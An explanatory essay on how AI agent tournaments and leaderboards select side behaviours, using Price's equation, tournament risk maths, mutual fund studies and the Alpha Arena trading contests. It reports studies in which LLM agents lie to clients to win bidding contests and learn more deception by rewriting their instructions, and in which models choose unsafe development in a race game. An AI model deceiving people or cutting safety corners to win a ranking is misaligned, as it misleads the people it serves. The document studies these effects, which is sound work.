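# What Competitive Agent Tournaments Reward Beyond the Score

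## How a tournament turns conduct into a ranking

In an AI agent tournament, several AI agents work under the same rules and an organizer ranks them by a measured result such as profit, wins or points. Researchers hold tournaments to compare models, and companies hold them partly for publicity. Tournaments range from card games and simulated shops to markets with real money.

Most entrants today are LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue text. It works as an agent when the software around it, called the harness, lets it use tools, read the results and continue for many steps without a person directing each one. The entrant is the model, instructions and harness together, so two entrants with the same model can behave quite differently.

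A tournament has an arena, a field, a scored objective, a ranking rule and a prize. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models competed one-on-one by writing programs that played against each other. The arena is one of six programming games, including poker and a tank battle. An entrant's field is the set of opponents it meets, here the other seven models. The scored objective is the quantity the organizer measures, which may be points, resources or survival, depending on the game. In each of 15 rounds, both agents edit their code and the programs play, and the agents receive the logs before editing again. Under the ranking rule, the model with the higher score wins the round, and the model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. A statistical fit then converts each model's share of tournaments won into an Elo rating. As in chess, the gap between two ratings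 represents the odds that one player beats the other. The prize in *CodeClash* is only a place on a public leaderboard, but in other tournaments it may be cash, customers or another round of training.

The organizer chooses nearly all of this, and the choices affect who wins. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating in CodeClash but came fourth in poker. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) moved one model from 19th place to 4th on a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes, just by adding ten copies of the other model whose presence helped it most.

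The organizer usually doesn't score how an entrant got its result. The entrant may have put everything on one trade, fixed prices with a rival vending business or used a bug in the game engine. Conduct like this is a side behavior, meaning that it isn't scored directly but may raise or lower the score.

Whether a side behavior helps an entrant depends a good deal on whether its absolute or relative score counts. An absolute score is what the entrant earns regardless of what the others earn, while a relative score, such as a rank, compares its result with theirs. In the contest that ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* describes, six models started with $10,000 each; a model's final balance was its absolute score, and its rank by final balance was its relative score. A price agreement that earns each member an extra $500 raises the members' absolute scores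 but doesn't change their order, and an outsider who undercuts the agreed price may pass them all. A bet that loses money on average is bad for an agent judged on its average balance, but an entrant in fifth place has very little to lose by taking it if only first place wins a prize. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long survey of the field, lists as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

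### Four routes from rank back to conduct

A ranking alone doesn't change anyone's behavior. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt, from selection pressure, which shapes what thrives and what people discard. A tournament can favor a side behavior only if its results affect what agents do next.

The quickest way is for the agent itself to adapt during the run. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a bidding contest of 50 scenarios in which two agents, each with a private profile of its real abilities and costs, compete for a client's contract. Their instructions give them only the goal of winning it. After a session, the agent reviews the transcript, draws a lesson and rewrites its own instructions, while its underlying model stays the same. With permission to deceive, an agent running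 on Qwen3-Max-Preview won 12% of contracts before the rewrite and 56% after a single rewrite, and it also made false claims more often. But an instruction to win doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what wins. In more than 65% of CodeClash rounds, every model outside the Claude Sonnet family made edits that neither the logs nor its own tests could justify. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may well read their logs better, but the score has little influence on an agent's conduct if the agent changes it more or less at random.

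Training is slower and goes deeper. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and has its parameters adjusted so that actions with higher reward become more likely. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes what this looks like at scale: 1,920 copies of a capture-the-flag game ran continually, with players drawn from a population of agents in training. Every 100 steps, each player's observations, actions and rewards went to a learning program, which updated that agent's neural network. If a trick regularly comes before reward, updates of this kind make it more common, whether or not anyone had the trick in mind. Luck gets in as well. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), the training system copies the parameters of well-performing agents over to others,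 and the paper notes that agents which were merely lucky in exploring their environment spread quickly this way. (It counts that as a benefit, since the whole population shares the discovery.)

Developers can test several variants of a model privately and publish only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A measured score is true skill plus noise, so the highest of several scores is on average too high. If the variants are equally good and the noise follows a bell curve, the best of two scores is on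 average about 0.56 standard deviations above the true skill, and the best of 27 is about two above.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. That gap is well within the margin of error, so a developer who publishes the higher score gains places without having a better model. Choosing between identical copies can't favor any side behavior, but choosing between different variants can. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Releasing the higher-scoring one would also have meant releasing whatever it did differently. Developers can go further by tuning a model for the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose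 from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Last, people adopt the winner. They do this most literally in copy trading. The cryptocurrency exchange BingX (2025) launched a contest in which customers watch AI models trade against each other and copy the top models' trades with their own money. It is less clear how much ordinary leaderboards influence adoption. All eight computer science researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them to roughly narrow the options, and colleagues had more influence on which model they chose. The sample is too small to settle the question, but it suggests that leaderboards influence adoption less than the attention paid to them would imply.

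*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment in which twelve agents donate resources to each other, and each recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. The six richest agents survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors'. This repeats for ten generations. Replacing agents between generations can represent users dropping an agent that does worse than its peers, or a provider swapping the prompt or model behind it.

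### When a ranking selects a side behavior

A side behavior can turn up in every game of a tournament without helping anyone win. CodeClash has a harmless example. OpenAI's o3 typically changed 51 lines of code per round, while the Claude Sonnet models changed more than 400. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between habits like these and win rate, so the ranking did not select for them. Selection requires that a behavior correlate with higher rank, or more exactly with the ranks whose agents somebody then keeps, copies, deploys or trains on.

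Evolutionary biology has an exact form of this test. George Price, a chemist who moved into evolutionary theory, published it around 1970. Without the part that deals with imperfect copying, it reads:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / mean(w)

Here z is how much of the trait an entrant has. It could be 1 if the entrant colludes and 0 if it doesn't, for example, or the share of its statements that are false. The entrant's contribution to the next population is w, which biologists call fitness and which could be measured in copies, users or money. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes it to be the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. Cov is the covariance, the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when entrants with more of the trait tend to contribute more to the next population.

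If two of four agents collude, average z is 0.5. If the organizer keeps the top two agents and makes one extra copy of each, the top two have w = 2, the bottom two have w = 0, and mean w is 1.

| Colluders finish | Average of w × z | Cov(w, z) | Colluders' share afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1st and 3rd | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 3rd and 4th | 0 | −0.5 | 0% |

If colluders finish first and third and the organizer keeps only the top two agents, the colluders' share stays at 50%, even though a colluder won. The colluders' average rank is 2 and the others' is 3, so collusion does go with slightly better rank, but the cutoff ignores this difference. If the organizer instead makes three copies of the winner, two of the runner-up, one of third place and none of last, colluders account for four of the six copies, and their share rises to 67%. The same standings can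 therefore make a behavior more common or leave its share unchanged, depending on how people use them.

Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation follows from definitions, like the remark that a team wins at football by scoring more goals, so it predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because applying it requires stating what z and w are. The covariance equals the slope of w against z multiplied by the variance of z, so if all the entrants behave alike, the variance is zero and the ranking can't select the behavior, however much it helps.

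In the bidding contest, before any rewriting and with no mention of deception in their instructions, each of the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions and won 2% to 10% of contracts. A ranking of those six could hardly have favored liars over honest entrants, because there were no honest entrants.

The simplified equation also assumes that copies match their originals, as Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023) state in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*. With LLM agents this condition often fails, because a language model that rewrites a strategy may bias it in some direction. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found a way to distinguish the effect of this bias from that of selection. Twenty agents, identical except for their instructions, did arithmetic for 25 rounds. When an agent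 went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In one version of the market, right and wrong answers earned the same, and agents paid for each token (roughly a word fragment) they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a neutral version, where chance alone decided who dropped out and who was copied, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but if rewording has any bias, it seems to favor accuracy, so the fall in the first version must come from selection. The giving game of Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral version, and some of the change across its generations may come from how each model rewrites what it reads.

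### Rank and cause

The arithmetic agents became inaccurate in a market that charged for length but put no price on accuracy. Length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across the experiment's 1,751 agents, so accuracy fell along with length. Biologists use the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms "selection for" and "selection of" to describe this. *The causal pie model* illustrates them with mice. If predators miss small mice, and the gene that makes mice small also gives them green eyes, there is selection *for* small size but only selection *of* green eyes.

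Ability could have the same role in a tournament as that gene. Suppose more capable models trade better and also spot more chances to fix prices. Colluders will then fill the top ranks, and anyone who copies the top-ranked models will spread collusion, even if the price-fixing earned nothing. The correlation between collusion and rank is enough to predict what spreads, but not to decide what to do about it, because a ban on collusion would not change those rankings.

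To find the cause, an experimenter has to change the behavior and keep the rest of the entrant the same. The bidding contest has a rough version of this. Explicit permission to deceive raised the share of GPT-5's conversational turns with false claims from 64% to 78%, but its win rate rose only from 6% to 8%, so more lying on its own made almost no difference. The much larger increase after agents rewrote their instructions is harder to interpret, since a rewrite can improve the honest part of a sales pitch along with the lies. A better comparison is with agents that were guided to stay truthful when they rewrote their instructions. Ying and colleagues tested this too, and found that the honest strategies carried over to unfamiliar contracts less well than the deceptive ones.

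## Why ranking by return favors large bets

Anyone can calculate the effect of bet size on rank without running a tournament. Suppose six agents trade for a fixed period, and only the one with the highest return gets a prize. Five of them trade cautiously. Their returns average 0% with a standard deviation of 10%, so each finishes between −10% and +10% about two-thirds of the time. The sixth makes much larger bets, and its returns average −5% with a standard deviation of 40%. All six returns are independent and follow bell curves.

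The risky entrant wins about 34% of these contests, roughly twice the one-in-six chance it would have if all entrants were equally likely to win. Each cautious entrant wins about 13%, despite trading better on average.

### The winner is the highest of several draws

To win with a return of x, the risky entrant needs all five rivals to finish below x. One cautious entrant does so with probability Φ(x/10), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Five independent entrants all do so with the fifth power of that probability. A return of 0% beats the whole field only 3% of the time, a return of 10% beats it 42% of the time, and a return of 20% beats it 89% of the time. A cautious entrant gets above 20% about once in 44 contests, while the risky one gets there in more than a quarter of them. Averaging over all the risky entrant's possible returns gives:

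P(risky entrant wins) = ∫ f(x) Φ(x/10)⁵ dx ≈ 0.341

Here f is the bell curve with mean −5 and standard deviation 40. The other five entrants share the remaining 66% chance of finishing first. Replacing Φ with 1 − Φ gives the risky entrant's chance of finishing last, which is about 44%, higher than its 34% chance of finishing first.

A quicker check avoids the integral. The best of five cautious returns averages 11.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.7%. The risky entrant's lead over that best rival averages −16.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of √(40² + 6.7²) = 40.6. If we approximate the lead with a bell curve, the risky entrant wins about 34% of the time.

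Coming last is no worse than coming second because both places earn the same reward. If everyone in the top three won the prize, the risky entrant would win it 45% of the time, compared with 50% for an average entrant. An organizer who dropped the worst performer after each contest would drop the risky entrant far more often than any other.

The number of rivals matters too. With the same two kinds of trader, and only one risky entrant, the odds are:

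| Entrants in the contest | Equal share | Risky entrant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% |
| 6 | 17% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 28% |

Large bets don't help in a two-way contest, but in a field of 20 they make the worst trader more than five times as likely to win as an equal 1-in-20 share would imply. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March in which firms draw their performance from bell curves with different means and variances. As the number of competitors grows toward infinity, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean.

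If people copy the winner, the risky strategy spreads. It then persists, because a lone cautious entrant among five risky ones wins only about 6.5% of the time. When all six are risky, each again wins one contest in six, but the field's average return has fallen from −0.8% to −5%.

### Which risks selection favors

Economists have long conjectured that winner-take-all contests breed risk-takers, but the conjecture needs some qualification. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) models a very large population that splits at random into groups. Every player inherits a fixed choice of lottery. The player with the highest outcome in each group leaves as many offspring as the group had members, all of whom inherit the winner's choice, and the losers leave none.

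In groups of two, some risky lotteries spread and others die out. A lottery that pays 1.5 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise has the same average as a sure payoff of 1, but it wins two-thirds of its matches against the sure payoff and takes over. Another lottery, which pays 2.5 one-third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, also averages 1 and varies even more, but it loses two-thirds of its matches against the sure payoff and disappears. With one opponent, success depends on how often a player comes out ahead, not by how much.

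Larger groups favor the lottery with the rare big payoff. A player who holds it among four players with the sure payoff wins a third of the time, more than the equal share of a fifth. In groups of five or more, holders of this lottery win more than their share in every mixture of the two. Dekel and Scotchmer prove a general version for large groups. One lottery *tail-dominates* another if it is at least as likely to exceed every outcome above some threshold, and strictly more likely to exceed the threshold itself. In large enough groups, a lottery that tail-dominates all the others takes over. Its payoffs below the threshold don't affect this result, so its average payoff doesn't either.

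The outcome changes again if the whole population plays in a single contest and one winner supplies the entire next generation, apart from rare mutations. Suppose one lottery pays 1 or 2 with equal chances and another pays 0 or 2. The first is better, but in a large population somebody always draws a 2, so the difference between 0 and 1 never affects who wins, and the population keeps switching between the two lotteries. To dominate reliably here, a lottery should be able to reach outcomes that the other can't. A single leaderboard whose winner everyone copies resembles this second model, and leverage (borrowing to hold a position larger than one's own capital) is a simple way for a trader to reach such outcomes.

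Players in these models choose only their lottery. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) also let contestants choose how hard to work, and found a single equilibrium with excessive risk and little effort. Effort does less to raise the chance of winning when results are noisier. If two equal contestants' results each have a standard deviation of σ, an extra point of average output raises the chance of winning by 1/(2σ√π), which is 2.8 percentage points when σ is 10 and only 0.7 when σ is 40. Both contestants can therefore work less by taking more risk. Hvide proposes giving the prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output, which can sustain high effort and low risk.

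The claim about effort is less certain than the claim about risk. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023), contestants choose the whole distribution of the shocks to their output, and giving the entire prize to first place brings out the most effort. In *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), each contestant wrongly thinks it is the favorite. Added randomness can hurt a favorite's chances, so overconfident players can end up taking less risk than rational ones. A language model that overestimates its trading skill might do the same, although nobody seems to have tested this.

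### What a very high return says about ability

Judged by final return alone, an entrant in the six-way contest that finished at +10% has a 7% chance of being the risky one. That chance rises to 23% at +20%, 75% at +30%, and 99% at +40%. An entrant's expected skill, measured by its long-run average return, therefore falls as its final return rises, from −0.4% for a finish at +10% to −3.8% for a finish at +30%.

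That example assumes that the worst trader makes the biggest bets, but this assumption isn't necessary. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and later fall even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. Roughly, an extreme result suggests an entrant whose results vary widely. Such results carry little information about skill, so the best guess of the entrant's skill moves back toward the average.

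Denrell and Liu's earlier 2012 model leads to the same conclusion through a different mechanism. Performance depends on merit and on a process that amplifies early luck, such as word of mouth. According to Liu and Tsay, merit varies less between people than the strength of this amplification does, so the very top performers tend to be those whose luck was amplified most, and those just below them have the highest expected merit. Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts on the US Billboard singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than 40 to 45. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Music charts aren't trading contests, and tastes change for reasons other than luck, so I would put more weight on the mathematics than on the chart data.

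### Fund managers in second place

The best-known field evidence comes from mutual funds. Investors put a lot of money into last year's top funds but withdraw much less from poor ones, and management companies earn a percentage of the assets. Individual managers often compete for rank too. Brown and Starks write in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry* (strategy+business) that a typical bonus might be a full year's base salary for finishing in the top quarter of comparable funds, half of that for the next quarter, and nothing below the median. A manager who is below the median in July therefore has little to lose from a bigger bet.

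Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for those bets in 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They treated each year as a separate tournament. For each fund, they calculated the return up to midyear and the ratio of volatility after midyear to volatility before it, then classified the fund as above or below the median on each measure. Midyear losers raised their volatility more than midyear winners did. The pattern was much stronger toward the end of the period, which the researchers connect with growing media attention to fund rankings.

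Later studies disagree about whether midyear losers raise their risk. Busse (2001) repeated the test with daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, and the effect disappeared. He traced the original result to monthly volatility estimates, which are biased when one day's return is correlated with the next. Ma, Tang and Wang (2024) report in their survey, *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, that Schwarz found a further bias in how these studies sort funds, corrected it in 2012, and again found midyear losers raising risk. Kempf and Ruenzi found this only in large fund companies; in small ones, midyear winners raised risk more. Either way, investors don't seem to benefit, since funds that shift their risk perform worse.

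Comparing losers with winners can't show which group changed its risk. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) argue in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that the leader does. In their model, three or more equally able funds compete for one prize, and all start with the most risk they can take. Halfway through, the trailing funds keep taking maximum risk. The leader drops to minimal risk only if its lead is large enough, because with several rivals there is a good chance that one of them gets lucky.

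Their daily data from 1999 to 2022 fit the model's prediction about leaders. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June cut their annualized volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and those with the largest leads cut the most. But trailing funds also cut theirs, by 0.34 points, which neither this model nor the original theory predicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that trailing managers worry about being fired. If so, finishing near the bottom carries an extra penalty, and the main condition for gambling no longer holds. An AI entrant can't be fired, though a poor finish may hurt its developer's reputation.

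Entrants can make these midcourse adjustments only if they can see their rivals' scores. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which the effect of relative pay on risk-taking depended critically on what participants knew about their peers' strategies and outcomes. The risky entrant in the six-way example doesn't need this information because it never changes its strategy.

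### What compounding does to large bets

So far each contest has been scored once. When an entrant reinvests its whole balance round after round, returns multiply. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75% of the money, although the average return is zero. In general, the balance after T rounds is the starting balance times (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_T), so the logarithm of the balance grows by log(1 + r) in each round. For moderate returns log(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2, and averaging gives:

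growth per round ≈ mean return − variance / 2

For a cautious entrant in the example, that is 0 − 0.10²/2, or −0.5% per round. For a risky entrant, it is −0.05 − 0.40²/2, or −13%. After 20 rounds, the typical cautious entrant has about 90% of its starting money and the typical risky one has about 7%.

Large bets lose their advantage gradually as contests get longer. If the logarithm of each balance changes by a normally distributed amount each round, with these growth rates, the risky entrant wins 28% of one-round contests. (This is below the earlier 34% because balances in this version can't fall below zero, which changes the shape of the returns.) After five rounds it wins about 17%, its equal share. After 20 rounds it wins 5%, and after 50 less than 1%. A "round" here is the time over which returns have a standard deviation of 40%, so a single round can include thousands of trades. The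 first season of Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between language models, lasted less than three weeks.

In 1956, the engineer John Kelly worked out how much to bet for the fastest long-run growth. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. Betting a fraction f of the balance on heads gives an average growth of 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f), which peaks at about 2% per round when f is 20%. Betting 40% makes growth slightly negative, even though every bet has a positive expected return. For an investment with mean return μ (above the cost of borrowing) and variance σ², the corresponding rule is to hold μ/σ² times one's capital. Holding twice that amount cancels all the growth, and holding more leads toward ruin.

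Going all in on every coin flip gives the highest average balance, 6.2 times the starting money after ten flips, but nearly all agents that do this go broke. The average comes from the 0.6% that win ten times in a row and finish with 1,024 times their money. A Kelly bettor with ten straight wins would have only 6.2 times its money, so any surviving all-in agent beats every Kelly bettor. If 100 agents go all in on separate coins, there is a 45% chance that at least one survives ten flips and takes first place. Over 20 flips, the chance is 0.4%. A larger field can make up for a longer contest, but only if it grows very quickly.

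Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and Market Behavior*, applied the same logic to a market in which investors trade with each other and reinvest. In each period one of several events happens, and each asset pays off in only one of them. If all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, an investor who divides money among the assets in proportion to the events' true probabilities eventually holds nearly all the wealth, unless others follow the same rule. Suppose two events have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and one investor splits its money 60/40 while another splits it 90/10. The second investor comes out ahead in 60% of single rounds, but its losses relative to the first are much larger than its gains, so after ten rounds the first investor is ahead 83% of the time.

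This kind of selection rewards well-sized bets as well as accurate beliefs. An investor who knows the true probabilities but bets too aggressively can lose out to one with slightly wrong beliefs and better-sized bets. The assumption of equal saving fits AI trading contests fairly well, since the entrants have no living expenses.

Large bets have the advantage when a contest is short relative to the volatility of the bets, the field is large, and only first place wins a prize. Resetting balances between seasons preserves that advantage, because a bankrupt entrant starts again with a new balance. Small bets have the advantage when entrants carry their balances over many rounds, or when everyone in the top half of the table is rewarded. Paying each entrant in proportion to its final balance is not enough to favor small bets, since an agent that cares only about its average payout should still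 stake everything on a coin flip with favorable odds. Dividing returns by volatility, as the Sharpe ratio does, reduces the advantage of large bets, though entrants can manipulate such scores too.

### Do language models gamble when they race?

An LLM agent may not make the bets that the mathematics shows will win. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a game about competing AI companies. Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also earns more in that round whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end gets a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie.

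Only a company that wins or ties risks losing everything it has earned. The probability of that loss is the company's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind keeps its small round payments.

Under these rules, taking a small risk yields more than taking a large one. In a nine-round race between two companies that always play Safe, each gets 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize, and even with the 90% maximum its chance of losing everything is only 10%, so its expected payoff is about 99. Playing Unsafe every round against the same Safe rival would yield about 12. The rate of Unsafe moves alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is timid or playing to win.

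Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players in an earlier version of the game averaged 56%. Pham and colleagues also broke down whole races by the maximum risk for five of the models:

| Model | Unsafe at 10% risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
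| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to risk, playing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. So some models do choose extreme policies, but in both directions. Individual humans spread over nearly the whole range, while most models each kept to their own narrow band.

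Falling behind had a clearer effect on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the human version in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They found no difference between the two higher risk levels and no link between Unsafe play and participants' measured taste for risk. Participants played Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to do so more when behind. These last two findings are exploratory, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano showed a similar tendency, playing Unsafe on 20% of moves when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

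Every condition had a rival and a prize, so these results don't show that racing *causes* models to take risks. The natural comparison would be a version in which each agent develops alone. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested only one model in detail, the small and older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

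Instructions in the prompt also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as risk-averse, risk-seeking, or at one of six levels in between. Moving from the most risk-averse description to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An entrant's tendency to make large bets may therefore depend as much on the person who wrote its prompt as on the model.

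## What live trading contests have rewarded

Alpha Arena, the best-known trading contest between language models, has had two seasons. In the first, in October and November 2025, six models each traded with $10,000 of real money for 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took the largest positions and won. That is expected from the mathematics of large bets, but a single contest can match a theory by luck, and the second season matches it less well.

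### Season 1: cryptocurrency

The startup Nof1 describes the first season of its contest, Alpha Arena, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price and let traders bet on a rise (a long position) or a fall (a short position), with leverage. Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its own account, and replied with an action. It got no news and didn't see its rivals' balances. All six models had the same instructions and a single goal, to maximize profit. To discourage risky trading, Nof1 also showed each model its own Sharpe ratio.

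One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades gives an idea of the scale of the bets. On October 19 its account was worth $10,259, and it already held $12,387 of the coin XRP. It then bought about $67,000 of bitcoin at 20 times leverage. Its positions now came to about 7.7 times the value of the account, so a 1% fall in both coins would have cost it 7.7% of its money. Bitcoin rose instead, and 16 hours later the position was up $1,756. Claude still lost almost a third of its money by the end:

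| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% |

These balances are calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. Other reports give different figures for the four losers. ForkLog, citing Nof1's founder Jay Azhang, listed Claude at $5,799, Gemini at $5,445, Grok at $4,208 and GPT-5 at $4,126, and noted that the contest's website showed different figures. The Protos figures are probably right, since they match the percentages in a Chinese review of both seasons, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and the gain for Qwen and loss for GPT-5 in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S.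 rivals post losses*. The only difference in the ranking is that Grok and Gemini swap fourth and fifth place.

Qwen made only 43 trades and mostly stayed out of the market, but Sina reports that it tended to use high leverage when it traded. According to Protos, Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, more than any other model, while Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades. That is about $38 per trade for Qwen and less than $6 for Gemini. Exchanges charge a percentage of a position's value, so Qwen's average position must have been roughly seven times as large as Gemini's.

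The same table supports large positions and infrequent shorting equally well as explanations for the season's results. Grok, Gemini and GPT-5 bet on falling prices much more often than the other three, and they took the bottom three places. If shorting had nothing to do with rank, the three most frequent short sellers would still fill the bottom half of a six-entrant table one time in 20, and comparing the winner and losers on enough traits will turn up a few that match the ranking this closely. With only six entrants, the correlation between bet size and rank would have to be above 0.81 to be statistically significant.

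The results also depended on when the contest ended. On October 27 Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money, and at one point DeepSeek led with a profit of more than $13,000. Qwen lost about 40% of its balance in the last week but still won because DeepSeek lost more.

### Season 1.5: US stocks and a visible ranking

Season 1.5 ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025. Eight models traded contracts that follow the prices of US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes four parallel competitions, or modes, and each model started every one of them with a separate $10,000:

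- In New Baseline, the models had market news, a memory and a chance to revise their own approach.
- In Monk Mode, the instructions emphasized preserving capital and managing risk.
- In Situational Awareness, the models could see their rivals' results and their own current rank.
- In Max Leverage, the models had to use high leverage on every trade.

*Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a science-fair paper by Lu that relays Nof1's descriptions of the modes, agrees with ForkLog that Max Leverage required leverage of 20 times for the Nasdaq index and 10 times for everything else. Sina instead describes the mode as only lifting the limits on leverage.

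Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and the 32 together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor reprinted in 2026. (A press release by SUI Group, which invested in Nof1, applies the count of six in 32 to both seasons. Eight models in four modes already make 32, so the count must cover Season 1.5 alone. Adding Season 1 gives eight profitable results out of 38.)

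Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in the rank-aware mode, where the ranking was visible. Its return across all four modes was 12.1%, so its other three accounts must have gained about 4.6% on average. The other seven models lost roughly 40% of their combined money. In the rank-aware mode, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt.

These results are evidence against the idea that recklessness wins. Azhang told Bloomberg that Qwen again readily used high leverage, but this time another model won. Forced leverage didn't produce the season's best result either, although it should have widened the spread of outcomes. It did at first, when Gemini was up 17% on the opening day of Max Leverage and DeepSeek had lost more than 10%. But over two weeks of repeated trades, large losses compound and high leverage multiplies the fees.

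Frequent trading is costly even without leverage. If each trade is as large as the account and costs 0.05% of its value, 158 trades use up about 8% of the balance and 1,418 trades use up about half. Lower trading costs alone may have helped Grok a good deal. Grok's 158 trades don't show that it was cautious, though, since each could have been very large and the published summaries don't give their sizes.

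Lu compared DeepSeek's accounts in two modes, New Baseline and Monk Mode, up to December 12, just after the official season. Both accounts averaged 9.4 times leverage, but the New Baseline account had lost about half its money, while the Monk Mode account was up 7% despite paying more in fees. Some of the paper's tables contain errors, so the figures are approximate, but a gap this large between accounts with the same model and average leverage suggests that leverage explains only part of a result.

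We can't tell from one run whether seeing the ranking helped Grok or changed how it traded. The rank-aware mode differed from New Baseline in its goal as well as its information. According to Lu, its aim was to become number one rather than to grow the account over the long run. Each model had only one account per mode. People noticed Grok's account because it had the best of 32 results, so its return probably overstates the benefit of whatever was different about that mode.

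Comparing Grok with Qwen can't isolate the ranking's effect either, since both saw it. Comparing Grok's trade count in this mode with its counts in the other three would be more useful, but even a large difference could come from the changed goal or from chance. Sina likewise concludes that nobody can tell whether Grok traded less in response to its rivals. A proper test would give many copies of one model the same goal and market data, then show only half of them the ranking.

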